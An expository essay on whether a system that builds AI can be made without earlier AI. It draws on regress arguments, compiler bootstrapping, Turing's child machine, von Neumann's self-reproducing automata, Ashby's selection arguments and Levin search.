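# Can a system that builds AI be made without earlier AI?

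## The regress and the terms needed to discuss it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that makes machines do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a text or proving a theorem. The term also refers to the systems themselves. Some of these systems write programs, and since writing programs is a large part of making AI, an AI can help make the next one and might in principle do the whole job. A "builder" here is whatever produces an AI system: a person, a natural process, a program or another AI. If the builder is itself an AI, one can ask what built it, and then what built the builder before it.

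Philosophers call a chain of this kind a regress, because each answer raises the same question again. A regress is not always a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares two cases. Every natural number has a successor, and few people find this endless series worrying, since nobody had reason to think that the numbers run out. The claim that every event has an earlier event as its cause also produces an endless series, but this one is more troubling because there is good evidence that past time is finite. So an endless series counts against a theory when there is independent reason to think that the things in the series are finite in number. AI systems are clearly finite in number, since electronic computers have existed for less than a century.

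### The argument

The regress becomes a proper argument with three premises:

1. Every AI has a builder.
2. Only an AI can build an AI.
3. The line of AIs is finite, and no AI built itself, either directly or by way of other AIs.

Suppose an AI exists, and call it A. By premise 1 it has a builder, and by premise 2 that builder is an AI, B. By premise 3, B is not A. B also needs a builder, an AI C, which can be neither B nor A, since otherwise an AI would have built itself, alone or with help. Each step adds a new AI to the list, so the list never ends, which contradicts the first half of premise 3. The three premises together therefore imply that there are no AIs.

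AIs exist, so at least one of the premises is false. Premise 1 is safe, because "builder" covers even a blind process. Premise 3 is about as safe. A builder has to exist before the thing it builds, which rules out loops, and nobody believes that computers have always existed. Premise 2 must therefore be false, which means at least one AI had a builder that was not an AI.

The philosopher David Sanford described the general pattern in *Infinity and vagueness* (1975), which lists five statements about a relation R that cannot all be true: (1) something has R to something; (2) R is asymmetric, so if a has R to b, b does not have R to a; (3) R is transitive, so if a has R to b and b has R to c, a has R to c; (4) whatever has R to something has something else with R to it; and (5) only finitely many things stand in R. For AI, R can be "is an AI that comes earlier in the line of builders than".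 "Built" would not work because it is not transitive, since the builder of my builder did not build me.

Premise 2 probably appeals to people because it seems to take intelligence to make intelligence. But that idea only supports the weaker claim that an AI needs an *intelligent* builder, and people meet that requirement. The weaker claim starts its own regress, about where human intelligence came from, and the usual answer is natural selection. The conclusion leaves open whether people could still make today's AI systems without AI tools, and whether AI could ever take over the work from people.

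### The prime mammal

A similar argument seems to show that there are no mammals. *Dennett's prime-mammal objection to the consequence argument* (Gustafsson, 2023) presents the version that the philosopher Daniel Dennett adapted from Sanford in 2003. Its premises are that every mammal has a mammal for a mother and that, if there have been any mammals, there have been only finitely many. But a single mammal would then need an endless line of mammal ancestors, so there cannot have been any mammals.

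Mammals exist, so the argument must contain a mistake, and most philosophers look for it in the word "mammal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* defines a term as vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. Vague terms give rise to the ancient paradox of the heap, or sorites, in which taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap, so by repetition a single grain is a heap. Gustafsson classes the mammal argument as a sorites in the form of a regress. The usual reply rejects the premise that every mammal has a mammal for a mother. Reptiles evolved into intermediate animals, the therapsids, and those evolved into mammals. As Vallicella points out in *Dennett on the Consequence Argument Against Compatibilism*, mammals therefore exist without either a first mammal or an infinite line of them. No mother in the series differed much from her young, and nobody can identify the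 non-mammal whose offspring was a mammal. Sanford had concluded more generally that such a premise can be untrue without any clear counterexample, and that a finite series can lack a definite first member.

This reply partly carries over to AI, because "AI" is vague too. People disagree about whether a chess program from the 1950s counts, or a spam filter. The mathematician Alan Turing declined to define "machine" and "think" and instead proposed the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which (Turing, 1950). Because "AI" is vague, there may be no fact about which program was the first AI. There is probably no sharp date at which an AI first built another, either, since an AI's help can range from suggesting one line that a programmer accepts to doing the entire task.

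The regress about AI fails even without an appeal to vagueness. Answering the mammal argument requires that appeal because mammals are born only to animals very like themselves, so every step is tiny. But a builder need not resemble what it builds. When a programmer writes a chess program, the chain goes from a person to software in one step, and the person is not a borderline case of an AI. Premise 2 therefore has clear counterexamples, unlike the premise about mammal mothers.

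The position of the border also makes no difference. People sometimes have to draw a line through gradual change, as they do with the voting age, an example Pollack uses in a blog post on Dennett's argument. Under a loose definition of AI, people built the first one with pencils and punched cards; under a strict definition that includes only recent systems, people built the first one with help from programs that don't qualify as AI. Gustafsson makes a related point against Dennett, who had used the mammal example to attack an argument that free will and determinism are incompatible. Gustafsson objects that the vagueness reply works on arguments that reach their conclusion through many intermediate steps, which that argument lacks.

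### What "build" can mean

A *model* is a trained network, which a computer stores as a long list of numbers called weights. One example is a language model, the kind of program that produces text in a chatbot. To make a model, somebody writes code that sets up the network and feeds it data, and somebody chooses the design, such as how large the network is, how its parts connect and which data it gets. *Training* then adjusts the weights automatically so that the model does better on examples or rewards. In the most common method, a program gives the network an example, measures the error in its output, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

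"Building an AI" can mean writing its code, choosing its design or producing its weights, and a single system may have a different builder in each sense. Ten years ago people wrote nearly all the code and chose most of the designs, but they did not produce the weights. Large models have billions of weights, too many to enter by hand, and nobody would know which values to choose. A fairly short program with no intelligence of its own produces the weights. If building an AI means producing its weights, almost every AI project therefore contains a counterexample to premise 2.

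To choose a design automatically, a program also has to propose candidates, and the set it can propose is its search space. It also needs an *evaluator*, a test whose scores determine which candidates it keeps. Exam questions with known answers can serve as an evaluator, as can the score in a game. Many current attempts to automate the work use a *research agent*, which is a language model that works in a loop with tools to write code, run experiments and act on the results. The *harness* is the ordinary code around the model that controls its prompts, memory, tools and search. People can write a harness by hand, but they cannot write the model that way.

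These terms help separate two questions that are often confused. The first is whether the first AI needed an AI to build it. The regress argument shows that it did not. The second is whether people can make, using no earlier AI, an *automatic* builder that produces AI systems without a person at every step. The regress argument doesn't answer this question, because it would hold even if people always wrote every AI by hand, or if no automatic builder worked without a trained model inside it. A research agent doesn't qualify as such a builder because it contains an earlier AI. A search program that people wrote line by line contains none, but experiments are needed to find out whether such programs can get far.

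Hall (2007) supposes in *Self-improving AI* that humans can build an AI equal to a human. Being equal to a human, that AI would be able to build another at the same level. It does not follow that either the humans or the AI could improve themselves without limit. The claim that an "intelligence explosion" could happen, the statistician I. J. Good's term for a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines, therefore needs a separate argument.

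### How compilers get started

Programmers solved a version of this puzzle long ago. A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text that people write, into machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates. They must compile it before they can run it, but they do not yet have a compiler for that language.

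Programmers can avoid the regress by writing the first compiler in another language. On a machine with no software, this means machine code or assembler, a notation with a short word for each machine instruction. The first compiler can be crude and cover only a small part of the language, as long as that part is enough to write a better compiler in. The crude compiler translates the better one, which can then translate its own source code and that of its successors. This is called bootstrapping, which means using a simple tool to make a better one of the same kind, then using that one to make the next.

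The first step is easier when other languages are already available, though not always easy. Wirth, in *50 Years of Pascal*, recalls how he and his assistants made the first compiler for Pascal, the teaching language he designed around 1970. They planned to write the compiler in Pascal, translate it by hand into the older language Fortran, and use the Fortran version to compile the original. The plan failed because Fortran had no counterpart to the data structures used in the Pascal version. A second attempt with a local language called Scallop succeeded. Standard Pascaline's *Pascal-P*, a history of the early compilers, reports that the hand-translated version then compiled its own Pascal source, which gave Pascal a compiler written in Pascal. Programmers who bootstrap a compiler today often have the new compiler translate its own source once more and compare the two results. Any difference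 points to a bug.

Later versions grow the same way. Ken Thompson, the main creator of the Unix operating system, was short of memory when he rewrote the compiler for his language B in B itself. According to *The B Programming Language*, each addition to the language enlarged the compiler until it barely fitted in memory, and rewriting the compiler to use the addition shrank it again. Ritchie's *The Development of the C Language* describes how Thompson prepared the first Unix programs on a larger computer and carried them to a smaller one on paper tape, until the smaller machine had its own editor and assembler.

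Scallop needed a compiler too, which moves the problem back, but the chain is short and people can follow it to its end. GNU Guix, a project that distributes free software together with the recipes for building it, has done this for an entire system. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* reports more than 22,000 packages whose build chain starts from a single 357-byte program called hex0. Hex0 turns a text of paired digits and letters into the bytes they stand for. Its own source is such a text, so a patient reader can check the program against it byte by byte. Hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool, hex1, and a handful of further tools lead to a simple compiler and then to Mes, which can compile programs in C, the language of much of the remaining system.

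Compilers also show that a system can depend on earlier versions of itself now even if it was first built without them. Rust's compiler is written in Rust, and building a new version takes an older one, but developers wrote the first in OCaml. Rickard's *Self-hosted Compilers and Bootstrapped AI* draws a parallel with AI, where developers trained early models on public data and now use the output of those models to train later ones. If the parallel holds, the fact that a developer needs earlier models today doesn't show whether the first models needed any.

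The parallel is weaker for improvement. A compiler translates a design but doesn't contribute to it. When it repeatedly compiles its own source code, it produces the same compiler, including any faults it has picked up. It improves only when someone like Wirth or Thompson thinks of a change and writes it into the source. Compiling is much more like producing a model's weights than choosing its design.

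### Turing's child machine

Turing estimated how much people would have to write to get a first AI. He guessed that a program able to play the imitation game well would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage, roughly half the capacity he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would write just over a billion digits if, as he noted, they discarded nothing, so he concluded that a faster method was desirable.

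The faster method was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. Turing compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that so small a mechanism would be easy to program. He expected teaching it to take about as much work as teaching a human child. Hall calculated that this teaching, part of one adult's time over twenty years, would take less than 1 per cent of the effort of writing the adult mind directly. Hall also thought that Turing's estimate of a billion digits was probably too low and that Turing was optimistic about how simple the child program would be. In 2007 Hall wrote that half a century of mostly direct programming had produced systems that couldn't learn and grow. Developers have since adopted a method much closer to Turing's plan, with a comparatively small program and very long training.

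A child machine takes less programming, but it still has to get its knowledge from somewhere. Turing saw that rewards and punishments alone would be a very slow way to teach it, because the amount of information it received could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He wanted the teacher to also be able to give it orders and state facts in some language. He expected that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine. He had tried all this on a small child machine and taught it a few things, but he admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

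Turing did not expect to find a good child machine on the first try. An experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it instead of waiting for one to occur by chance. Turing's experimenter is a person, so an automatic builder would need a program to judge the machines and think of changes.

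## What a machine needs to build a machine as complex as itself

Turing left the judging of child machines to a person. Giving the whole job to a machine raises a different worry, because machines normally make things simpler than themselves. A lathe, for example, is more complicated than the bolts it cuts. If every machine were like this, an AI could build only AIs less capable than itself, and a line of such builders would soon end. John von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966) gives the reasoning behind this worry. To build another automaton, an automaton (a machine that acts by fixed rules) apparently needs both a complete description of the other and rules for carrying out the work, so it must contain more than it makes.

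In lectures given in 1949, von Neumann discussed two conclusions that contradict each other, though each seems obvious while one is thinking about it. One is that an automaton can only make automata simpler than itself. The other comes from living things, which have offspring as complex as themselves and, over long periods, far more complex descendants. He proposed that each conclusion is right within its own range. Below some minimum level of complexity, an automaton can only make simpler ones, and above it, an automaton can make others as complex as itself or more so. He guessed that the threshold lies in the millions of parts, if the parts are simple and come in one or two dozen kinds, but he admitted he had no good estimate.

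### The constructor, the copier and the tape

In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann outlined a machine that builds a complete copy of itself, to show that a machine can get past this threshold. The machine sits in a reservoir where many loose parts float, catches the ones it needs, and assembles them. According to von Neumann's editor, Arthur Burks, the parts included switches for handling signals, rigid girders, a "muscle" that contracts, and devices that weld parts together or cut them apart.

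Von Neumann got the idea from Turing's universal machine, which can imitate any other computing machine, even a much larger one, if given its description on a tape. He thought this no more mysterious than reading a dictionary and a grammar and following them. Turing's machine only writes symbols, so von Neumann changed the output to machines made of the same parts as the builder. The tape is also made of these parts. In one version it is a chain of girders, where a side piece stands for 1 and a missing one for 0.

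Write φ(X) for a tape that describes a machine X. The builder has three units:

- *A*, the constructor, reads φ(X) and builds X from loose parts, whatever X is.
- *B*, the copier, duplicates any tape without acting on what it describes.
- *C*, the controller, switches A and B on in the right order and handles the results.

In the version from the 1949 lectures, B first replaces φ(X), the tape describing X, with two copies. A then builds X, using up one copy. Finally, C attaches the other copy to X and releases the pair from the machine.

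Nothing so far is self-reproduction, but X can be any machine, including A + B + C. If the tape is φ(A + B + C), the process runs as follows:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) and (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The last item is an exact copy of what was there at the start. The parent no longer has a tape, but B can fix this by making three copies instead of two and leaving one with the parent.

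Von Neumann argued that he could use the machine in its own definition without circularity, because he had defined A and B before mentioning any particular X, and had defined C in terms that apply to every X. Only then did he choose A + B + C as the value of X. He also pointed out that none of the three units can reproduce itself, so self-reproduction requires them to work together. A turns descriptions into objects, B copies tapes, and C can do little more than start the other two and join or separate things.

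A machine can also build offspring with abilities it lacks. Suppose F is any other machine, such as a calculator. Given the tape φ(A + B + C + F), the builder A + B + C produces A + B + C + F with a copy of that tape, so the child has a calculator and the grandchildren will too. A random change to the tape's description of F turns F into some F′, which later generations inherit, but a random change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

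Von Neumann's design answers the argument that a maker must contain more than it makes. The builder, A, is a fixed machine of limited size, but it can build much larger machines because the extra complexity is in the instructions on the tape. As von Neumann says, a larger product needs a larger set of instructions. A builder's own complexity therefore does not limit what it can build, though the design does not show where a tape describing something better would come from.

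### Why the tape does not have to describe itself

The tape seems to pose a further obstacle. A complete copy of the machine includes the tape, so the tape apparently has to describe itself as well as A, B and C. That description would also be part of the tape and would need its own description, and so on without end. This regress resembles the one about builders in form, but it concerns what a single machine must contain.

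von Neumann's later, more exact model shows that the difficulty is real. In this model, which he worked on in 1952 and 1953, space is an endless grid of square cells, each of which is in one of 29 states and interacts with its four neighbours. To describe a machine that fills a rectangle of *n* cells, his code uses *n* + 6 numbers, *n* + 5 commas and a full stop. Each symbol takes up at least one cell, so the tape needs at least 2*n* + 12 cells. The tape for a machine is more than twice as large as the machine and can't possibly fit inside it.

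The solution is to describe only A + B + C on the tape and use the tape in two ways. A follows it as instructions to build the new machine, and B copies it symbol by symbol without interpreting it. Because the new machine gets its tape from B, the tape doesn't need to describe itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that this double use avoids the infinite regress of description.

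A short computer program does the same thing. The following two lines of Python, a common programming language, print exactly the two lines themselves:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program under the name `s`, with a gap marked `%r`. In the template, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. So the program uses the template once as a pattern to follow and once as material to insert. If the template contained its own full text instead of a gap, it would never end.

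Adding an F takes one more line, which must also go into the template:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)\nprint(2 + 2)'
print(s % s)
print(2 + 2)
```

This program prints its own three lines and then the number 4. If somebody changes the last line to `print(3 + 3)` without changing the template, the program prints 6, but its copy still contains `2 + 2`, so the change is lost after one generation. If somebody makes the change only in the template, the program still prints 4, but its copy and all later copies print 6. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* (Rocha, 2025) makes the same point about von Neumann's machine, whose offspring inherit changes to the description but not changes to the machine. The paper compares the machine's two uses of its tape to the way cells translate DNA into proteins and also copy it for their descendants. Von Neumann proposed his scheme before anybody knew the structure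 of DNA.

Von Neumann gave two reasons for having B copy a tape instead of the machine itself. To copy the machine, B would have to probe each part to find out its state, and probing a working machine may trigger it and change it, while a tape stays still as B reads it. He also thought it very likely that a general method for copying machines without a description would lead to a logical contradiction, but he did not prove this.

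### Generation rank

The design shows that some machines can build machines as complex as themselves, but not how to tell which ones can. In *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011) propose a measure for this called generation rank. They prove that in most cases the rank strictly and irreversibly falls from parent to descendant, and that an entity can avoid this decline if and only if its rank meets a certain threshold. From this they derive the minimum information needed to specify such an entity and the minimum length of its description in a given language.

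A simple definition in the same spirit shows why such results hold. Let the rank of a machine be the number of generations in the longest line of machines that could descend from it, assuming loose parts never run out. A machine that can't build any machine has rank 0. One that can build only machines of rank 0 has rank 1. In general, if a machine has a finite rank *n*, its children have rank at most *n* − 1, because a child with a line of *n* generations would give its parent a line of *n* + 1. A finite rank therefore falls with each generation until it reaches 0, and only a machine whose line can go on without limit can avoid this decline.

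The threshold appears when there are only *N* kinds of machine. A line of *N* generations after the founder contains *N* + 1 machines, so at least two are of the same kind. The steps that led from the earlier one to the later one can repeat indefinitely, so a machine that can found a line of *N* generations can also found an endless one.

Suppose a workshop has a mill that can make lathes, a lathe that can make presses, and a press that makes only washers. Their ranks are 2, 1 and 0, and the mill's line ends after two generations. If an engineer improves the press so that it can make mills, all three machines have unlimited rank, because the mill makes a lathe, the lathe makes a press, and the press makes another mill. This is true even though none of them can make its own kind directly. Similarly, a group of AI systems, or of AI systems and people, might continue a line that no member could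 continue alone.

Kabamba and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated robot arm that moves in a plane and assembles another arm from components. A copy succeeds if every component lies within a permitted distance of its proper place. Because of the way the arm moves, small errors can grow from one generation to the next until an arm fails to build a working successor. The decline stops when the arm senses and corrects its errors. The computed thresholds agree with the simulation both with and without this correction.

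Suppose an arm works only if its placing error is at most 1 millimetre, the first arm's error is 0.1 millimetres, and each new arm has twice the error of its builder. The first arm's descendants have errors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 millimetres. Three of them work and the fourth does not, so the first arm has rank 3 and the third descendant has rank 0, although both were built to the same plan. If each arm instead corrects its work until the new arm's error is 0.1 millimetres, the rank has no limit. Whether a machine is above the threshold therefore depends on both the plan and how accurately the machine carries it out.

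Under the simple definition, unlimited rank does not indicate intelligence. The two-line program above has unlimited rank because each copy can print another, but no copy is better than the one before it.

### Offspring that prove more theorems

Asking whether offspring can be better than their parent requires a task in which "better" has an exact meaning, such as proving theorems. The logician John Myhill showed in 1964 that a machine can have offspring that prove more theorems than it can.

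An older theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel shows how this is possible. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of deduction, and a machine can list the system's theorems by applying the rules in every possible way. Gödel proved that a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Let the machine M₀ list the theorems of a system T₀ whose axioms are all true statements about whole numbers. True axioms never lead to a contradiction, so T₀ is consistent, but M₀ will never list the statement that it is consistent.

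Writing that statement down is still mechanical, so M₀ can build a second machine, M₁, with the same axioms and one more, "T₀ is consistent". M₁ proves everything that M₀ proves and at least one theorem that M₀ doesn't. Since the new axiom is true, the same argument applies to M₁, which can build a stronger machine, M₂, and so on indefinitely.

M₀ can't prove that the new axiom is true, so whoever put the recipe into M₀ had to know that it was safe to follow. If T₀ had contained a false axiom, the recipe could have produced a successor that proves contradictions. The gain is also limited because the successors aren't necessarily any faster at finding proofs that mathematicians want.

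The whole line is limited as well. A programmer who has M₀ can write one program that simulates M₀ and all its descendants and lists everything any of them proves. The descendants prove statements that M₀ does not, but M₀'s program already determines everything they prove. New information can enter the line only from outside, for example through experiments or chance.

### What carries over to AI

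Von Neumann's machine has to find, sort and weld its parts, but software avoids nearly all of this work. A trained model is a file, so an ordinary copy command does the job of B. An AI with access to its own weights and a suitable computer could therefore make its equal without any skill in AI research, much as a photocopier can reproduce a physics paper. The threshold for making an equal is very low for software, and the hard part for AI is the step from F to a better F′.

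The result also depends on what counts as a part. Von Neumann warned against choosing parts so large that they already contain what needs explaining. If whole organisms count as elementary parts, assembling an organism from them would teach us nothing about how organisms work. A research agent is a similar case, since one of its parts is a finished language model. Von Neumann also thought that starting from single atoms would get the inquiry stuck on questions of physics, and he saw no rigorous rule for choosing the right size of part.

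Von Neumann's term for complexity was "complication", by which he meant how involved the things a machine can do are, rather than how involved the machine itself is. He called the concept "vague, unscientific, and imperfect" and believed that nobody could define it properly before studying some critical examples, as physicists had done with energy and entropy.

Whether a machine can build something more complex than itself depends on how complexity is measured. If complexity means the length of an object's shortest description, a program that runs without chance or outside input can never produce anything much more complex than itself, because "the output of this program" already describes the product. A few lines of code can print a billion digits of pi, so by this measure the digits are about as simple as the code. The old intuition about makers is nearly right here, if the tape and any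 other input count as part of the maker. No such rule holds if complexity is measured by what a machine can do. A short training program can't translate French, but the model it produces from a large collection of text may translate it well. Claims about AI building better AI usually concern abilities, which neither the self-reproducing machine nor generation rank measures.

Scholars also read the design more as a theory of evolution than of copying. Von Neumann noted that growing crystals reproduce in a trivial sense, and suggested requiring that a self-reproducing machine also be able to pass on mutations. Rocha, citing the artificial-life researcher Barry McMullin and his own earlier work, considers the possibility of open-ended evolution perhaps the most important consequence of keeping the description separate. On this reading, complexity can grow from the threshold onward, but whether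 it does depends on which changes to the tape occur and which of the changed machines survive. Von Neumann promised firm answers on construction and self-reproduction but not on evolution from less to more efficient machines, because the meaning of "efficiency" was not clear enough.

The machine was also hard to build, even on a computer. *From Idea to Reality* reports that one machine with its tape would take up about 200,000 cells of the grid, and that the first implementation, with some simplifications, did not appear until 1995. The design leaves out fuel and energy. It also has no means of repair, so almost any damage would stop it. Rocha blames this fragility on the artificial settings in which people have implemented the theory, noting that living cells are robust although they use the same separation of machine and description. He argues that redundancy in the code could make artificial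 versions less brittle.

None of this work explains how the first machine above the threshold arises. *From Idea to Reality* compares the constructor to a huge Lego kit whose instruction manual is also made of Lego, and notes that von Neumann's problem did not include where the kit came from. Von Neumann said only that if a living organism ever arose by some peculiar accident, there would soon be many. By his account, a machine below the threshold could not have built the first one above it, because it makes only machines simpler than itself.

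Robot colonies planned for other worlds would start from a "seed" that people on Earth design and build. Menezes and Kabamba (2008), in *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems*, ask what seed a colony needs if engineers want to launch as little mass as possible. Their seed contains resources as well as robots, because a robot can't reproduce without something to work on. *A New Solution to the Optimal Seeding Problem* (2018) defines a seed as a part of the colony that can manufacture all of it. People can start a line of AI builders in the same way, but this doesn't explain the origin of people, who were not manufactured.

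## How selection can produce intelligence without an intelligent builder

Von Neumann showed how a machine with the right description could build something more complex than itself, but not where the description would come from. Selection could produce it without anyone writing it. A random process changes existing descriptions, a test keeps the changes that help, and the descriptions get better although nothing in the process understands them.

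### Can a chess machine outplay its designer?

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who also studied self-regulating machines, asked in 1952 whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He excluded wins by brute calculation, because a machine that examines a million positions could beat a person who has time for fifty just by applying that person's own method faster. Ashby wanted to know whether a machine could come to play better than its designer knew how to make it play.

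The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, raises the general question of whether a machine can show more "design" than its designer gave it. The old argument from design for the existence of God rests on the supposedly self-evident premise that a machine can't.

Ashby thought a chess-playing machine could outplay its designer if it had a source of variation and a way to select. If the designer writes down a good move for every position, the machine plays exactly as well as that list. But if a random source keeps altering how the machine plays, and the machine keeps only the alterations that win more games, it can pick up moves the designer would never have thought of. The chess knowledge comes from the results of the games, not from the random source, so the designer doesn't need to have it. The editor's introduction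 concludes that the true designer of such a machine is its builder together with the environment that sends the machine information.

### Amplifying selection

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, extended the idea from chess to problems in general. He first observed that producing answers is easy, because any long enough random sequence contains all of them. His example was the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50, there are about 2⁷³ strings of that length, so about 73 binary digits can identify one. An air molecule turns left or right after each collision, and one can read its turns as binary digits. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation more than 100,000 times a second.

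Random processes that spell out a true equation also spell out every false equation of the same length. A child who doodles formulas likewise produces both true and false ones, and learning mathematics teaches the child to leave out the false ones. Ashby concluded that solving a problem is a matter of selection, so a machine that selects better than its designer would be an "intelligence-amplifier".

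A machine can select better than its designer, even though the designer decides what it selects. Ashby compared the opposite view to a medieval engineer's reasoning that no machine worked by a man can give out more work than the man puts in. A stoker only shovels coal into a furnace, but the burning coal keeps a whole factory turning. Selection can also work in two stages. A gardener picks a sieve, and the sieve then separates all the stones from the soil. Ashby gave an example with numbers. Someone who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, chooses Green, which takes one bit of information. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits.

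Ashby had built a small machine that worked like this, the homeostat. It had four boxes of components, each with a needle, that acted on one another. Whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, the machine changed its internal connections according to a table of random numbers until they did. The table provided about 300,000 combinations. A bystander could set the machine up in any way. Ashby had specified only that the needles should settle at the centre, and he did not know beforehand which combination would make them do so.

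Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification* describes the general arrangement as one system that generates alternatives and another that selects among them by a criterion from outside. Intelligence enters through the choice of criterion and the construction of the machine, and the designer doesn't need to know all the alternatives. Krippendorff's example is a chess program that surpasses its programmer partly by computing more alternatives, the kind of win Ashby had excluded.

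### Twenty switches

Random variation is useless if the search takes too long, and Ashby expected critics to say that it would. He imagined a chess position with ten men on each side and about six possible moves for each man. Looking two moves ahead for both players gives roughly 6⁴⁰ possibilities, and a machine that checked a million a second would need almost a billion billion years. It would take that long to test every combination as a whole, but a better test can make the search far shorter.

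Suppose a box has 20 switches, each either up or down, and a lamp that lights only when all 20 are in the right position. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings. A person with only the lamp to go by must try them one at a time, which could take twelve days at one per second. If the box instead has a dial that shows how many switches are right, the person can flip the first switch, leave it if the number rises, and put it back if the number falls. Doing the same with the other 19 switches gives the right setting after only 20 trial flips.

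Both searches use the same switches and have the same answer, but they differ in how much each test reveals. A dark lamp rules out one setting in about a million, while each dial reading rules out half of the settings that are still possible. Twenty halvings reduce 1,048,576 settings to one. Ashby derived the same lower limit for any search. The shortest possible time is proportional to the number of binary digits needed to write down the answer.

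Switches can also be tested in groups. If the box had four lamps, one for each group of five switches, a person could solve each group in at most 32 tries and the whole box in at most 128. Finding the right setting for *n* components with *k* possible values each takes up to *kⁿ* trials if only the whole can be tested, but at most *kn* if each component can be tested separately. Ashby's example had 1,000 components with 100 values each. Testing them separately takes at most 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one per second. Testing every combination takes 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, which is 1 followed by 2,000 zeros. Even at a million trials every microsecond, that would take 10¹⁹⁸⁸ seconds.

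A misleading dial can be worse than no dial. Suppose the right setting is all switches up, but the dial shows the number of switches that are down, except that it jumps to 100 when all are up. A person who starts with half the switches down and keeps every flip that raises the number will end with all of them down, as far as possible from the right setting, while a person searching at random would sometimes find it.

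The evaluator supplies much of what an intelligent designer would otherwise supply. A good dial lets someone set the switches on the box without knowing what each one does. The person who makes the test often doesn't need to know the answer either. For example, someone can measure how far a model glider flies without knowing the best wing shape, and use the measurements to find which changes help.

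Ashby thought that real problems usually allow something better than the single lamp. In nature, small changes tend to have small effects, so a near miss often scores almost as well as a hit. Large systems often contain parts that hardly affect one another, and past experience can rule out whole regions of the search. He thought chess was a poor guide to what machines could do, because moving a rook by one square can abruptly change the value of a position.

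### Running every program

An automatic builder of AI has to search among programs, and the most general search of this kind takes only a few lines to describe. The mathematician Leonid Levin published it in 1973, and it is now called Levin search or universal search. Levin recalls that he was excited by Andrei Kolmogorov's work on measuring information and noticed that similar constructions gave the best possible algorithm, up to a constant factor, for any search problem.

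*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, starts with two programs that can solve a problem when nobody knows which is faster. Running both at half speed and stopping when either finishes takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Universal search does the same with all programs. Since there are infinitely many, they can't have equal shares of the time, so a program that is *l* bits long gets a share of 2⁻ˡ, which halves with each extra bit.

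Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a version for an ordinary computer, which runs one program after another in rounds. The time limit T starts at 2 and doubles each round, and a program of *l* bits may run for T × 2⁻ˡ steps:

| Time limit T | Each 1-bit program | Each 2-bit program | Each 3-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 step | not run | not run |
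| 4 | 2 steps | 1 step | not run |
| 8 | 4 steps | 2 steps | 1 step |

After running each program, the search tests the program's output and stops if it solves the problem. Programs are encoded so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total for a round to at most T steps.

Suppose a program of *l* bits solves the problem in *t* steps, including the time to check its answer. It gets enough time once T reaches 2ˡ × *t*. All the rounds up to that point add up to less than 2T, so the search takes fewer than 2ˡ⁺¹ × *t* steps, or at most double that if 2ˡ × *t* falls between two rounds. The search therefore takes roughly 2ˡ times as long as running the program.

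Levin search contains no AI, and a person can write it in an afternoon. If some program produces an AI, and a test can identify an AI, the search will eventually find such a program. So a system that builds AI can, in principle, be made without earlier AI.

In practice, the factor 2ˡ makes the search impractical for all but tiny programs. If a 20-bit program takes one second to run and check, the search needs about 2²⁰ seconds, or twelve days, the same as for the switches. If a 100-bit program also takes one second, the search needs about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, or 4 × 10²² years, which is roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. At eight bits per character, 100 bits is about twelve characters, the length of `print(2 + 2)`. A 2,000-character page of code has 16,000 bits.

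The search also needs a way to check success, since most programs print nonsense or never stop. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, points out that Levin search is effective only if checking is fast, and that many problems don't have the form it requires. One of his examples is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Turing's imitation game would be far too slow a check, because a human interrogator would have to talk to every candidate. An automatic exam would be faster, but the search stops at the first program that passes, even if that program can do nothing else. For example, a short program that prints the right 20 answers would pass an exam of 20 yes-or-no questions.

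Hutter describes another algorithm, which searches for mathematical proofs that a program is correct and fast. Apart from some fixed extra time, it takes at most five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof. He admits that the bounds on the extra time are "tremendous" and that the result doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems. Intelligence is surely one of those, since nobody has a formal definition from which to prove that a program is intelligent.

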